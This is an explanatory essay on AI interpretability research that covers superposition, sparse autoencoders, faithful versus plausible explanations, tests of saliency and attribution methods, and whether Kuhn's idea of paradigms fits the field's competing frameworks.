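# Choosing Between Competing Paradigms in AI Interpretability Research

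## Paradigms, explanations and the parts of a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, why a neural network does what it does. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are good enough. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only this process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

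The researchers who want to supply that understanding disagree about what it should consist of. Suppose two groups study the same language model. One group reports several thousand "features", patterns in the numbers that the model computes while it reads a text, each of which matches something recognisable. The other group thinks features are the wrong thing to look for and instead reports "mechanisms", pieces of the model's fixed, learned numbers that each do one job. Both groups can show examples that look right. A funder with one grant to give must then choose between them, as must a reviewer assessing a paper or an engineer who needs to know whether a safety monitor built on one of these explanations will work. The same dispute exists in the field. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, broke a small language model down into features, while *Mech interp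 is not pre-paradigmatic*, a 2025 post by the researcher Lee Sharkey, argues that mechanisms are the more fundamental unit.

### Neurons, weights and activations

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

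For example, a layer of two neurons might receive the inputs 3 and 1. If the upper neuron has weights 1 and −2 and a bias of 0.5, its total is 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If the lower neuron has weights −1 and 1 and no bias, its total is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. These results are the neurons' activations, and the list (1.5, 0) is the activation of the layer, which the next layer takes as its input. Different inputs would produce different activations, but the weights stay fixed after training. Sharkey and colleagues describe the weights and biases (together, the parameters) as implementing the algorithm that the network has learned, and the activations as what that algorithm transforms between input and output. Researchers who look for features study activations, while those who look for mechanisms, in Sharkey's sense, study weights.

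Two numbers define an arrow from the centre of a sheet of paper to a point on it. Similarly, the activation of a layer with 512 neurons is a list of 512 numbers, which defines an arrow in a 512-dimensional space. Much interpretability work is based on the idea that the directions of these arrows have meaning, and that single neurons only sometimes do.

### Features and superposition

A neural network is easier to explain when each neuron stands for one recognisable thing. Some neurons come close. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves. But Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in the same classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and in their small language model they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers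 call such neurons polysemantic. They are a problem for any explanation that goes neuron by neuron, because knowing that the language model neuron is active, for example, doesn't tell us which of the four kinds of text it is responding to.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by making the feature the unit of explanation. Roughly, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, but nobody has made that definition exact. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only concepts that people understand, which excludes anything that AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, may have discovered about chemistry before chemists did. They settled on the third: a feature is any property to which a sufficiently large network would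 reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular. More than two years later, Sharkey and colleagues still listed the nature of features among the most significant open questions, so a paper's count of the features it has found depends on an unsettled definition.

The definition comes with a claim about format, the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and when several features are present the network adds their directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Bricken and colleagues recount that Li and colleagues found an apparent counterexample, a network whose features were not directions, and that Nanda then found another interpretation of the same network in which they were. The question is hard to settle partly because the answer depends on what one takes the features to be,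 as Elhage and colleagues themselves remark.

According to the superposition hypothesis, features don't match neurons one to one because a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving the features overlapping directions. For example, suppose two neurons represent three features, where feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these directions have length 1 and are evenly spaced around a circle. The neurons in this example have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative. The first neuron's activation changes when any of the three features appears, so that neuron is polysemantic.

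A later layer reads a feature back out by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding up the products. A final ReLU then sets any negative result to zero.

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Activation of the two neurons | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
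| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A appears alone, B and C still register at −0.5, which is called interference. Under the current definition, given in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), two features interfere whenever the product of their directions, calculated as above, is not zero. Negative interference is harmless while only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets it to zero. Positive interference is worse because it can make an absent feature look present, though a negative bias in the layer removes small amounts of it. When two features are present, the triangle returns both at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel out and the layer looks the same as it would for an empty input.

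So the arrangement is useful only if the features are sparse, meaning that they seldom occur together. If each of the three appears independently in 5 per cent of inputs, two or more coincide in about 0.7 per cent of inputs, compared with 50 per cent if each appears in half of all inputs.

Elhage and colleagues showed that networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. The same network without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Larger layers have room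 for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. However, these were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers said it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues trained models that allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four contexts that never coincide, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that word perfectly and gives equal probability to the other three words the rest of the time, for an average loss (the error score that training reduces) of about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always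 gives equal probability to two words, and the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer holds features in superposition, researchers need a way to extract them. After 2022, most adopted the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that learns to re-express the activations of the network under study without changing that network.

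The procedure starts by running the original network on a great deal of text and recording the activation x of one layer each time. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. The encoder, the front half of the autoencoder, subtracts a bias from x, multiplies by its own learned weights, adds another bias and applies a ReLU. Out comes a list of strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, none of them negative. This list is usually much longer than the list of neurons. Theirs ran from 512 entries to 131,072, and they gave most of their attention to a version with 4,096. The decoder, the back half, holds a dictionary with one direction d for each strength, and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

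x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a bias. Training adjusts encoder and dictionary together so as to make the following quantity small:

(squared difference between x and its reconstruction) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the total size of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input, and the constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some later versions limit the number of active strengths directly. Every direction has length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty simply by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

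The triangle shows why the penalty is needed. Its three directions add up to zero, so the activation (0.5, 0.87) is A plus B at strengths (1, 1, 0), but strengths of (2, 2, 1) or (3, 3, 2) produce exactly the same activation. Reconstruction error is therefore the same for all three answers, and the penalty favors the first because its strengths sum to 2, while the others sum to 5 and 8. That is the right choice if features really are sparse, which is an assumption about the network that the penalty builds into the method. If the input in fact contained all three features at strengths 2, 2 and 1, the answer with the lowest score would be wrong even though its reconstruction was perfect.

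After training, a researcher collects the texts on which a given direction's strength is high and tries to name that direction. Careful writers call the dictionary entries "latents" and reserve "feature" for what the network itself represents, because the two may not match. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are made of features or whether features are a convenient description. They also deliberately avoided more powerful algorithms because they worried these might extract information from the activations that the network itself cannot access.

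One check is to replace the real activations with the reconstructions and measure how much worse the network performs. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million latents. The patched model performed only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power, so the dictionary had failed to capture much of what the layer was doing.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

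An explanation of a network is an understandable account of why it produces its outputs. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's logic. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. A printout of every weight and multiplication would be entirely faithful, but nobody would learn anything from it. A false explanation that convinces people is dangerous because it gives them unfounded confidence in the system.

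The best-known example comes from attention scores. In an older type of language model, a recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and produces a list of numbers for each position. An attention step then gives each position a score and bases the prediction on the weighted sum of the lists. Highlighting the highest-scoring words can misrepresent the model's reasons because, as Madsen and colleagues explain, the recurrent network can mix information between positions. Suppose a model of this kind screens job applications and recommends a candidate whose form reads "captain of the men's chess club, then five years as an engineer". The word "engineer" has by far the highest score and looks like a sensible reason, but the numbers stored at that position may carry what the network picked up from "men's". If so, deleting "men's" would reverse the recommendation, while changing "engineer"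 to "gardener" would make no difference. The scores would describe the attention step accurately but give a false account of which words mattered, and a reader couldn't detect this from the highlighted text.

Plausibility is generally a poor guide because networks need not solve problems the way people do. Sharkey and colleagues note that one small network learned to do modular addition (adding as on a clock face) using a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and that researchers understood this only in retrospect. Someone asked to guess the method might well have suggested that the network carries digits.

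### Kuhn's cycle

Groups that disagree about the parts of a network also tend to disagree about what counts as a result. One group may treat a newly labelled latent as a finding while another considers it irrelevant. The standard vocabulary for such disagreements comes from Thomas Kuhn. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) defined paradigms as "universally recognized scientific achievements" that, for a while, give a research community its typical problems and its idea of a good solution. One sympathetic reader found that the book used the word in at least twenty-two ways, and Kuhn reduced these to two in a 1969 postscript. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is a solved problem that serves as a model for solving others. In the wide sense, it is all the beliefs, values and techniques that a research community shares. Arguments about interpretability mostly use the wide sense.

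Kuhn describes science as a cycle. Before a field has a common paradigm, schools compete, and each author has to argue for the foundations from scratch. Research on electricity was like this in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters, until Benjamin Franklin's work won most of them over. Normal science follows, in which researchers take the foundations for granted and solve puzzles that the paradigm raises. Some puzzles resist solution, and Kuhn calls a finding that contradicts what the paradigm leads researchers to expect an anomaly. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* treats polysemantic neurons as the anomaly that undid the practice of explaining networks neuron by neuron.

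Scientists don't abandon a paradigm as soon as they find an anomaly, and often they shouldn't. For sixty years, Newton's theory seemed to predict only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to the earth. In 1750, Clairaut showed that the error was in how the mathematics had been applied, not in the theory. A discrepancy in Mercury's motion looked no more serious, but it persisted until general relativity replaced Newton's theory. Astronomers at the time had no sure way of telling whether an anomaly came from the theory or from a mistake in applying it.

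When important anomalies persist, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. Versions of the paradigm typically multiply. By the early 1770s, the phlogiston theory, which explained burning by the release of a substance, had almost as many variants as there were chemists working on gases. A crisis can end when the old paradigm handles the problem after all, or when researchers leave the problem for a later generation. A rival paradigm can also appear and start a fight over its acceptance, which may end in a paradigm shift. Kuhn insists that scientists drop a failing paradigm only when they have another to replace it, so they always compare the two paradigms with each other as well as with the world. According to the encyclopedia entry *Thomas Kuhn*, no rule settles that comparison, though Kuhn did name criteria that scientists weigh. He also thought that rival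 paradigms may be incommensurable, meaning that they lack any common measure.

In his 1969 postscript, Kuhn loosened the scheme in ways that matter for a young field. He now held that a crisis usually precedes a revolution but need not. He also granted that the competing schools of the early period have paradigms, though not yet the kind that reliably yields solvable puzzles. Finally, he allowed that a revolution can be small, taking place within a community of fewer than twenty-five people without scientists in neighboring fields noticing.

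## Which paradigms interpretability research has

The number of paradigms in interpretability depends on how finely one divides the field, if a paradigm can belong to a community of fewer than twenty-five people. Madsen and colleagues divide the whole field into two paradigms, one in which developers design a model with explanation in mind and one in which somebody explains the model afterwards. Lee Sharkey's June 2025 post, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, covers only mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by its internal parts and how they work together. The post divides the history of mechanistic interpretability into periods, none of which matches either of Madsen and colleagues' paradigms.

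### Explaining a model by design or afterwards

In the intrinsic paradigm, developers constrain a model's architecture so that the explanation is part of the model. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of questions that a person can read. Among neural networks, Madsen and colleagues mention prototype networks, which classify an input by finding similar examples in the training data. In the post-hoc paradigm, developers train a model without regard to explanation, and someone applies an explanation method later. One such method computes the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. This method works on almost any neural network.

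Each paradigm combines a belief about faithfulness with a belief about performance. Researchers in the intrinsic paradigm believe that nobody can faithfully explain a model that wasn't designed to be explained, so they consider black boxes (models whose workings people can't read) too risky for important decisions. They also believe that intrinsic models can perform as well as black boxes. Post-hoc researchers believe that people can explain black boxes, though perhaps with great difficulty, and that black boxes will suit a wider range of tasks.

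Madsen and colleagues think the choice depends more on habit than on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that people often cite. Companies prefer ready-made, general-purpose models and think about explanation later, and most researchers pursue predictive performance alone, so intrinsic models are always catching up. Defenders of the intrinsic paradigm answer that the companies are short-sighted, because an unexamined model can do serious harm and laws increasingly require explanations.

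Madsen and colleagues call the two paradigms incompatible because the intrinsic paradigm makes explanation part of a model's design, while the post-hoc paradigm begins only when the design is finished. Their beliefs about faithfulness contradict each other, but their beliefs about performance don't, since an intrinsic model might match a black box at scoring loan applications even if only the black box could also summarise a contract. Madsen and colleagues accept that the paradigms may serve different needs. Intrinsic models suit critical decisions, while post-hoc explanations suit work such as drug discovery, where a laboratory experiment can test what the explanation suggests.

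### Explanations that failed

Both paradigms have produced explanations that looked sound for a few years. In the intrinsic paradigm, attention scores seemed from 2015 to show which words a model relied on. Starting in 2019, a series of papers disputed this because the rest of the network can mix information between positions, as in the chess club example.

Neural module networks had a similar problem. They answer a question by assembling a small program out of sub-networks. To find the longest field goal in the second half of a football match, a network might run find-max-num(filter(find())), where "find" locates the field goals, "filter" keeps those from the second half and "find-max-num" picks the largest number. The program is readable, but each sub-network is a black box, and little guarantees that it does what its name suggests. If "find" already ignores the first half, "filter" may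 do nothing, and the program then misstates which sub-network does which step.

In both cases the developers had constrained only part of the model. A decision tree doesn't have this weakness. Madsen and colleagues say that such basic models can't compete with neural networks, but on some tasks they can. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) trained several models to sort criminal defendants into two risk groups. Logistic regression, little more than a weighted sum of the inputs, and a neural network with four hidden layers both reached 84 per cent accuracy. On data about loan applicants, logistic regression reached 74 per cent and the neural network 70. These were small tables with 7 and 20 columns, so the results support the intrinsic paradigm's position on performance for sentencing and lending data, but not for images or language.

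One popular post-hoc technique searched for the image that activates a neuron most strongly. According to Madsen and colleagues, later experiments, theoretical work and studies with human participants showed that these images don't help people work out what a particular neuron does, although networks probably do represent concepts such as noses or dogs somewhere. The images had seemed good evidence of what a neuron detected because they often looked like noses or dogs.

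Another technique is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a network's activations to predict, for example, whether each word is a noun or a verb. If the classifier succeeds, they conclude that the network has learned parts of speech. Researchers later tried probes on untrained networks and randomised data and got results that were just as good. A probe can evidently learn the property on its own, so its success is weak evidence of what the network learned unless the researcher also reports this comparison.

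### Testing importance measures

Importance measures have attracted the most criticism. They score each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table, by how much it mattered to the prediction. Papers on these measures call the parts "features", a term that in the previous section meant properties that the network represents.

For an image, the numbers form a saliency map, a picture that highlights the important pixels. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model. They first replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it fitted more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained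 on the true labels. If a method produces the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights or shuffled labels, the map can't explain what the network learned.

Plain gradients passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed the first test because its maps didn't change even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model or training data. People had probably found them convincing because it's natural to expect a bird's outline to matter to a network that recognises birds.

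Integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave mixed results. The bird was still visible in the map after randomisation, but the pixels that counted for and against the prediction had changed so much that the correlation with the original map fell to zero.

Passing the tests shows that a map depends on the weights and the training data, but not that it gives the right reasons. A scrambled copy of a correct map would also change whenever the weights did. Researchers still treat a pass as evidence of more than this dependence. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the weight test on a model that highlights its own salient regions. The maps changed, and the paper takes this as a sign that the regions are "indeed what the model sees".

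Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen importance measures disagree about the same prediction. They then applied six of these measures to models trained on tables, news text and images. For the news classifier, they compared the 11 words that each measure ranked highest. For most pairs of measures, fewer than a tenth of these words had the same rank in both lists. Agreement looked higher on a table of data about defendants, but they compared the top five of only seven columns, so any two lists had to share at least three.

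On images, LIME and SHAP, which both alter parts of the input and record how the output changes, had a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement depends on the size of the pieces being scored, because LIME and SHAP scored whole regions and the other two scored single pixels. But the methods differed as well, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of method.

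Disagreement between methods doesn't show that any of them is wrong, because they measure somewhat different things, but practitioners still have to choose. In a second study, 25 participants compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. About a third of the time they preferred one because it fitted their intuition better, which amounts to choosing the more plausible explanation. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86 per cent of responses described either an arbitrary rule for settling disagreements or no way of settling them, though this represents 12 of only 14 people.

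*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods disagree less. But two methods can agree on a false explanation. A model trained this way also doesn't fit the post-hoc paradigm's definition, because its developers had explanation in mind.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to SHAP, integrated gradients and any other feature importance measure that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the features' importance numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output over some baseline inputs. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model.

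Suppose a lender's model uses only the number of credit cards an applicant holds, and the baseline is an applicant with none. The table shows the percentage chance of approval under two possible models.

| Credit cards | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 |
| 4 (the applicant) | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 70 | 50 |

With a single input, completeness fixes the importance of the applicant's cards at 60 − 20 = 40 points under both models. A fifth card would help the applicant under model A and hurt under model B, so the applicant can't use the importance number to decide whether to get one.

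Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs exist for any two ways a model might behave near the applicant, provided that the class of models is flexible enough to include bent lines like model B. Neural networks of reasonable size are. Take any rule that guesses from the importance number alone which behaviour the model has. Let its specificity be the chance of a correct guess that it guarantees for every model that behaves like A, and its sensitivity the same for B. Then

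specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit, so no such rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

Because a worst case may not be typical, they also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. On simple tables, plain gradients and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did better, but on images every method was close to chance.

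The theorem does not apply to much of post-hoc explanation. The lender could answer the applicant's question by running the model with five cards, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly in this way once the user has a definite question. Scoring inputs in groups may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions with one group of correlated inputs, and a positive result for methods that score groups.

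Madsen and colleagues see this history as a cycle of proposing post-hoc methods and debunking them. They argue that nobody can prove a good method will never appear, but that without guarantees nobody could recognise one. This is too pessimistic about questions whose answers can be checked directly, like the one about the fifth card, but fairer about requests for a model's reasons in general. They therefore propose three new paradigms, all of which train otherwise ordinary networks with explanation in mind.

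### The two waves of mechanistic interpretability

Most mechanistic interpretability is post-hoc by Madsen and colleagues' definition, because it studies networks that have already been trained. Its researchers often call it pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no paradigm yet. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* argues that the field has had a paradigm from the start, taken from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of how networks of simple units can compute and learn.

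Sharkey's evidence is a list of parallels between interpretability research and neuroscience. The inherited concepts include the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can be added together in the same neurons. Among the methods, collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly resembles Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 work on brain cells, and switching off part of a network resembles cooling or burning part of a brain. The standards also match, with neuroscientists reporting a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005 and AI researchers reporting a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021.

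Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes smaller ones, which he calls waves. The first lasted from about 2012 to 2021. Some machine learning researchers doubted that deep networks had any interesting structure, so finding and documenting such structure was a contribution in itself. Polysemantic neurons brought this wave to a crisis. Researchers had identified them in deep networks by 2016, and in 2018 Chris Olah, a leading figure in the field, began to stress how much trouble they caused. Sharkey finds it curious that these neurons surprised researchers, since neuroscientists had been describing neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998.

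The second wave began in 2022 with the toy models of superposition, and sparse autoencoders soon followed. Researchers could still contribute by finding understandable structure, but now in dictionary latents instead of neurons. They could also fix flaws in the autoencoders or use latents for a practical task. Sharkey thinks this wave entered its own crisis in 2025, after mixed results on practical tasks added to several unexplained findings. He suggests that parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights, might lead to a third wave, but says it isn't one yet.

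These dates are one participant's judgement. Sharkey calls the post "vague and handwavy" and bases his claim of a second crisis partly on a feeling. He also acknowledges that some researchers see less need for a new paradigm and still do good work in the old one.

### Whether the field is pre-paradigmatic

Some commenters on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* thought it had answered the wrong question. One wrote that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic mean it has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Another suggested saying plainly that it "lacks good paradigms". The post partly anticipates this objection. Sharkey calls the inheritance from computational neuroscience unfortunate, because that field hasn't made much progress either, but he maintains that a paradigm can exist without anyone being happy with it.

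Kuhn's later position, that even the competing schools of a young science have paradigms, settles much of this dispute. It matters more whether the inherited ideas reliably yield solvable puzzles, and so far the results are mixed. Researchers used these ideas to develop a method for dealing with polysemantic neurons within about a year of the toy models, but they haven't agreed on a definition of a feature.

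A commenter with a background in neuroscience thought the parallels were too loose. The commenter argued that many of the concepts date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped, so they don't belong to neuroscience in particular. Nearly every science also turns something up or down to see what happens, the commenter added, so switching off neurons is weak evidence of a parallel. Sharkey concedes much of this in the post, writing that the choice of parent field is subjective and that someone who sees mechanistic interpretability as a branch of machine learning could validly call it pre-paradigmatic.

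A more serious complaint about the same choice of parent field is that the post leaves out nearly all other research on explainable AI. The commenter who raised it argued that Olah introduced the name "mechanistic interpretability" to distance his work from methods with known weaknesses, and that mechanistic methods then repeatedly failed in the same ways. The history of probing gives this argument some support. Anyone who knew how well probes do on untrained networks had a good reason to try sparse autoencoders on untrained networks too.

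Adam Shai, another commenter, asked what researchers should do differently if Sharkey is right. Sharkey replied that he wasn't sure the question mattered much in practice. He thought knowing more neuroscience might have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount.

### What "mechanistic" means

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, confirm the commenter's account of the name. Olah coined it around 2020 to separate the study of circuits from saliency methods, which were drawing growing criticism, including from Adebayo and colleagues. The contrast was real in research on images, but from 2021 his group turned to language models, where another community had been studying attention, neurons and probes since about 2016. The newcomers often came from outside the field, drawn by arguments that language models might threaten human survival, and until mid-2023 they published mostly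 on blogs and forums. Many researchers in the older community didn't know this work existed, and when they saw it, they complained that it reinvented their methods.

The word "mechanistic" now has at least four meanings. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research finds causal mechanisms inside a network. The standard example is the induction head. Given the sequence ABABA, this part of a language model attends to what came after an earlier A, which leads the model to predict B. In the broad technical sense, any study of a network's activations or weights is mechanistic. People also use the word for whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces, or for interpretability research as a whole.

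Suppose a linguist trains a probe to find grammatical gender in a language model's activations and shows only a correlation. Her work is mechanistic if the term covers any study of a network's internals, but not if it requires causal evidence. If the term means work by the mechanistic interpretability community, whether hers counts depends on whom she works with.

Some researchers want an even stricter definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output and would exclude the induction head. Researchers who call their work mechanistic have also started using gradient-based importance measures, which the name was meant to exclude. A funder therefore learns little about a proposal's methods or standard of evidence from the word "mechanistic" in its title.

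### Writing a framework down

Dividing methods into intrinsic and post-hoc highlights a choice that exists only before training. A bank that hasn't built its model yet can still choose an intrinsic one, but a bank that has bought a black box can only explain it afterwards. The same division puts saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders in one category, although they describe different things. Sharkey's waves show when researchers moved from neurons to directions, but they leave out importance measures and the option of designing a model to be explained. Saphra and Wiegreffe's division by community helps explain why two groups run similar experiments without citing each other, but a reviewer can't use it to judge whether either group is right.

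A reviewer can rely less on these labels by writing down three things about each framework:

1. **Unit of explanation.** Take one of the paper's results and note what it is about, such as a pixel, a neuron, a direction or a named module. If the paper defines one thing and measures another, as when it defines features and measures latents, write down both.
2. **Method.** Note how the researchers find these units, whether they change how the model is trained, and what the method assumes in advance, such as sparsity.
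3. **Standard of success.** Note which result the researchers present as a success and which result would have made them report a failure. If no result would have, they are probably judging by plausibility.

| Framework | Unit | Method | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural module networks | Named sub-network | Build the model out of modules, then train it | An accurate model whose program people can read |
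| Saliency maps | Pixel | Compute gradients in a trained model | At first, a map that looks right; after 2018, also one that changes with the weights |
| First wave | Neuron | Find the inputs that activate it most | An understandable neuron or circuit |
| Second wave | Direction in activation space | Train a sparse autoencoder on activations | An understandable latent, a better autoencoder or a practical use |

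The last column of the saliency map entry changed while the unit and method stayed the same, so each entry is worth dating and checking against recent papers.

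## Checking whether two frameworks really conflict

Two frameworks can differ in unit, method and standard of success without contradicting each other. A street map and a rail map of the same city have few symbols in common, but a visitor can use both unless they put the station in different places. A reviewer can look for a disagreement of this kind by asking three questions about a pair of frameworks:

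1. **Do they explain the same behaviour?** An account of how a model stores people's names doesn't compete with an account of how it adds numbers.
2. **Do they use their shared words in the same sense?** If they don't, the reviewer should restate both claims without those words and see whether they still disagree.
3. **Do they predict different results for some intervention?** An intervention is a deliberate change to the input or to the network itself, such as deleting a word or overwriting an activation.

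The conflict is real if the frameworks explain the same behaviour and still predict different results once the wording is sorted out.

### Incommensurability

Kuhn thought that supporters of rival paradigms always talk at least slightly at cross-purposes, because the paradigms are incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces the term to Euclid, who applied it to lengths with no common measure, such as the side and diagonal of a square. According to the philosopher Howard Sankey, Kuhn first used the term for differences in meaning, method and observation, but later restricted it to differences in meaning.

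Ptolemaic astronomers counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicans did the reverse. The sentence "planets orbit the sun" therefore makes no sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary. Adding a new word wouldn't help, because the two theories sort the same objects into groups that only partly overlap.

Paradigms can also differ over which problems matter and what counts as solving them. Many physicists at first rejected Newton's theory because it didn't explain what makes bodies attract each other, which followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected of any mechanics. Dotan and Milli (2020) describe a similar change of standards in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*. Deep learning became popular after its success in the 2012 ImageNet image-classification contest. They argue that researchers then also began to judge models in settings with plenty of data and computing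 power, where deep learning does best. A type of model that does better on small datasets gets little credit under that standard.

The most controversial part of Kuhn's idea was his claim that scientific training shapes what people see. For example, an Aristotelian saw a weight falling with difficulty where a Newtonian sees a pendulum. Similarly, a researcher trained on single neurons may see a neuron that responds to cats and cars as one strange detector, while a researcher who knows about superposition may see two overlapping directions.

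Kuhn himself insisted that incommensurable theories can still be compared in part. He came to describe the problem as local, affecting a few connected terms. Followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus disagreed about what a planet was, but both could predict where Mars would appear on a given night, and anyone could check their predictions. Kuhn also thought that a scientist could learn both vocabularies, as a bilingual person does, even where no translation exists. Scientists may still weigh accuracy, simplicity and scope differently, so they can reasonably disagree even after comparing the theories.

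In interpretability, a network's output after an intervention can serve the same purpose as Mars's position in astronomy. Two groups that disagree about what a feature is can both predict what the model will write after someone deletes a word or overwrites an activation.

### "Feature" and an apparent conflict

Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean different things. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) separate two of these meanings with a standard distinction from philosophy, between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the part of the system that carries the information, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers also use "feature" for the parts of an input that importance measures score.

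Suppose two groups study the same model, which screens job applications. One group trains a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and reports that the model has no gender feature. The other group deletes "men's" from "captain of the men's chess club", sees the model's recommendation change, and reports that gender is the decisive feature. Their reports seem to contradict each other.

However, one group is explaining how a layer stores information, and the other is explaining a recommendation. They also use "feature" differently. Restated without that word, the first report is "no single latent in this dictionary responds to gender", and the second is "removing a gendered word changes the recommendation". Both could be true if the network spreads gender over several directions or stores it in another layer. The first group made no prediction about what happens when somebody deletes "men's",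 so the reports don't conflict. They would if the first group had concluded that the model doesn't use gender, because deleting the word should then change nothing.

### Autoencoders that differ only in their seed

Groups that use the same method and define "feature" the same way can still report different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

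To compare the dictionaries, they paired each latent in one with a latent in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. For directions of length 1, cosine similarity is the dot product used earlier to measure interference, and it equals 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They did the pairing once with the encoders and once with the decoders, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees) each time. The dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their latents. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

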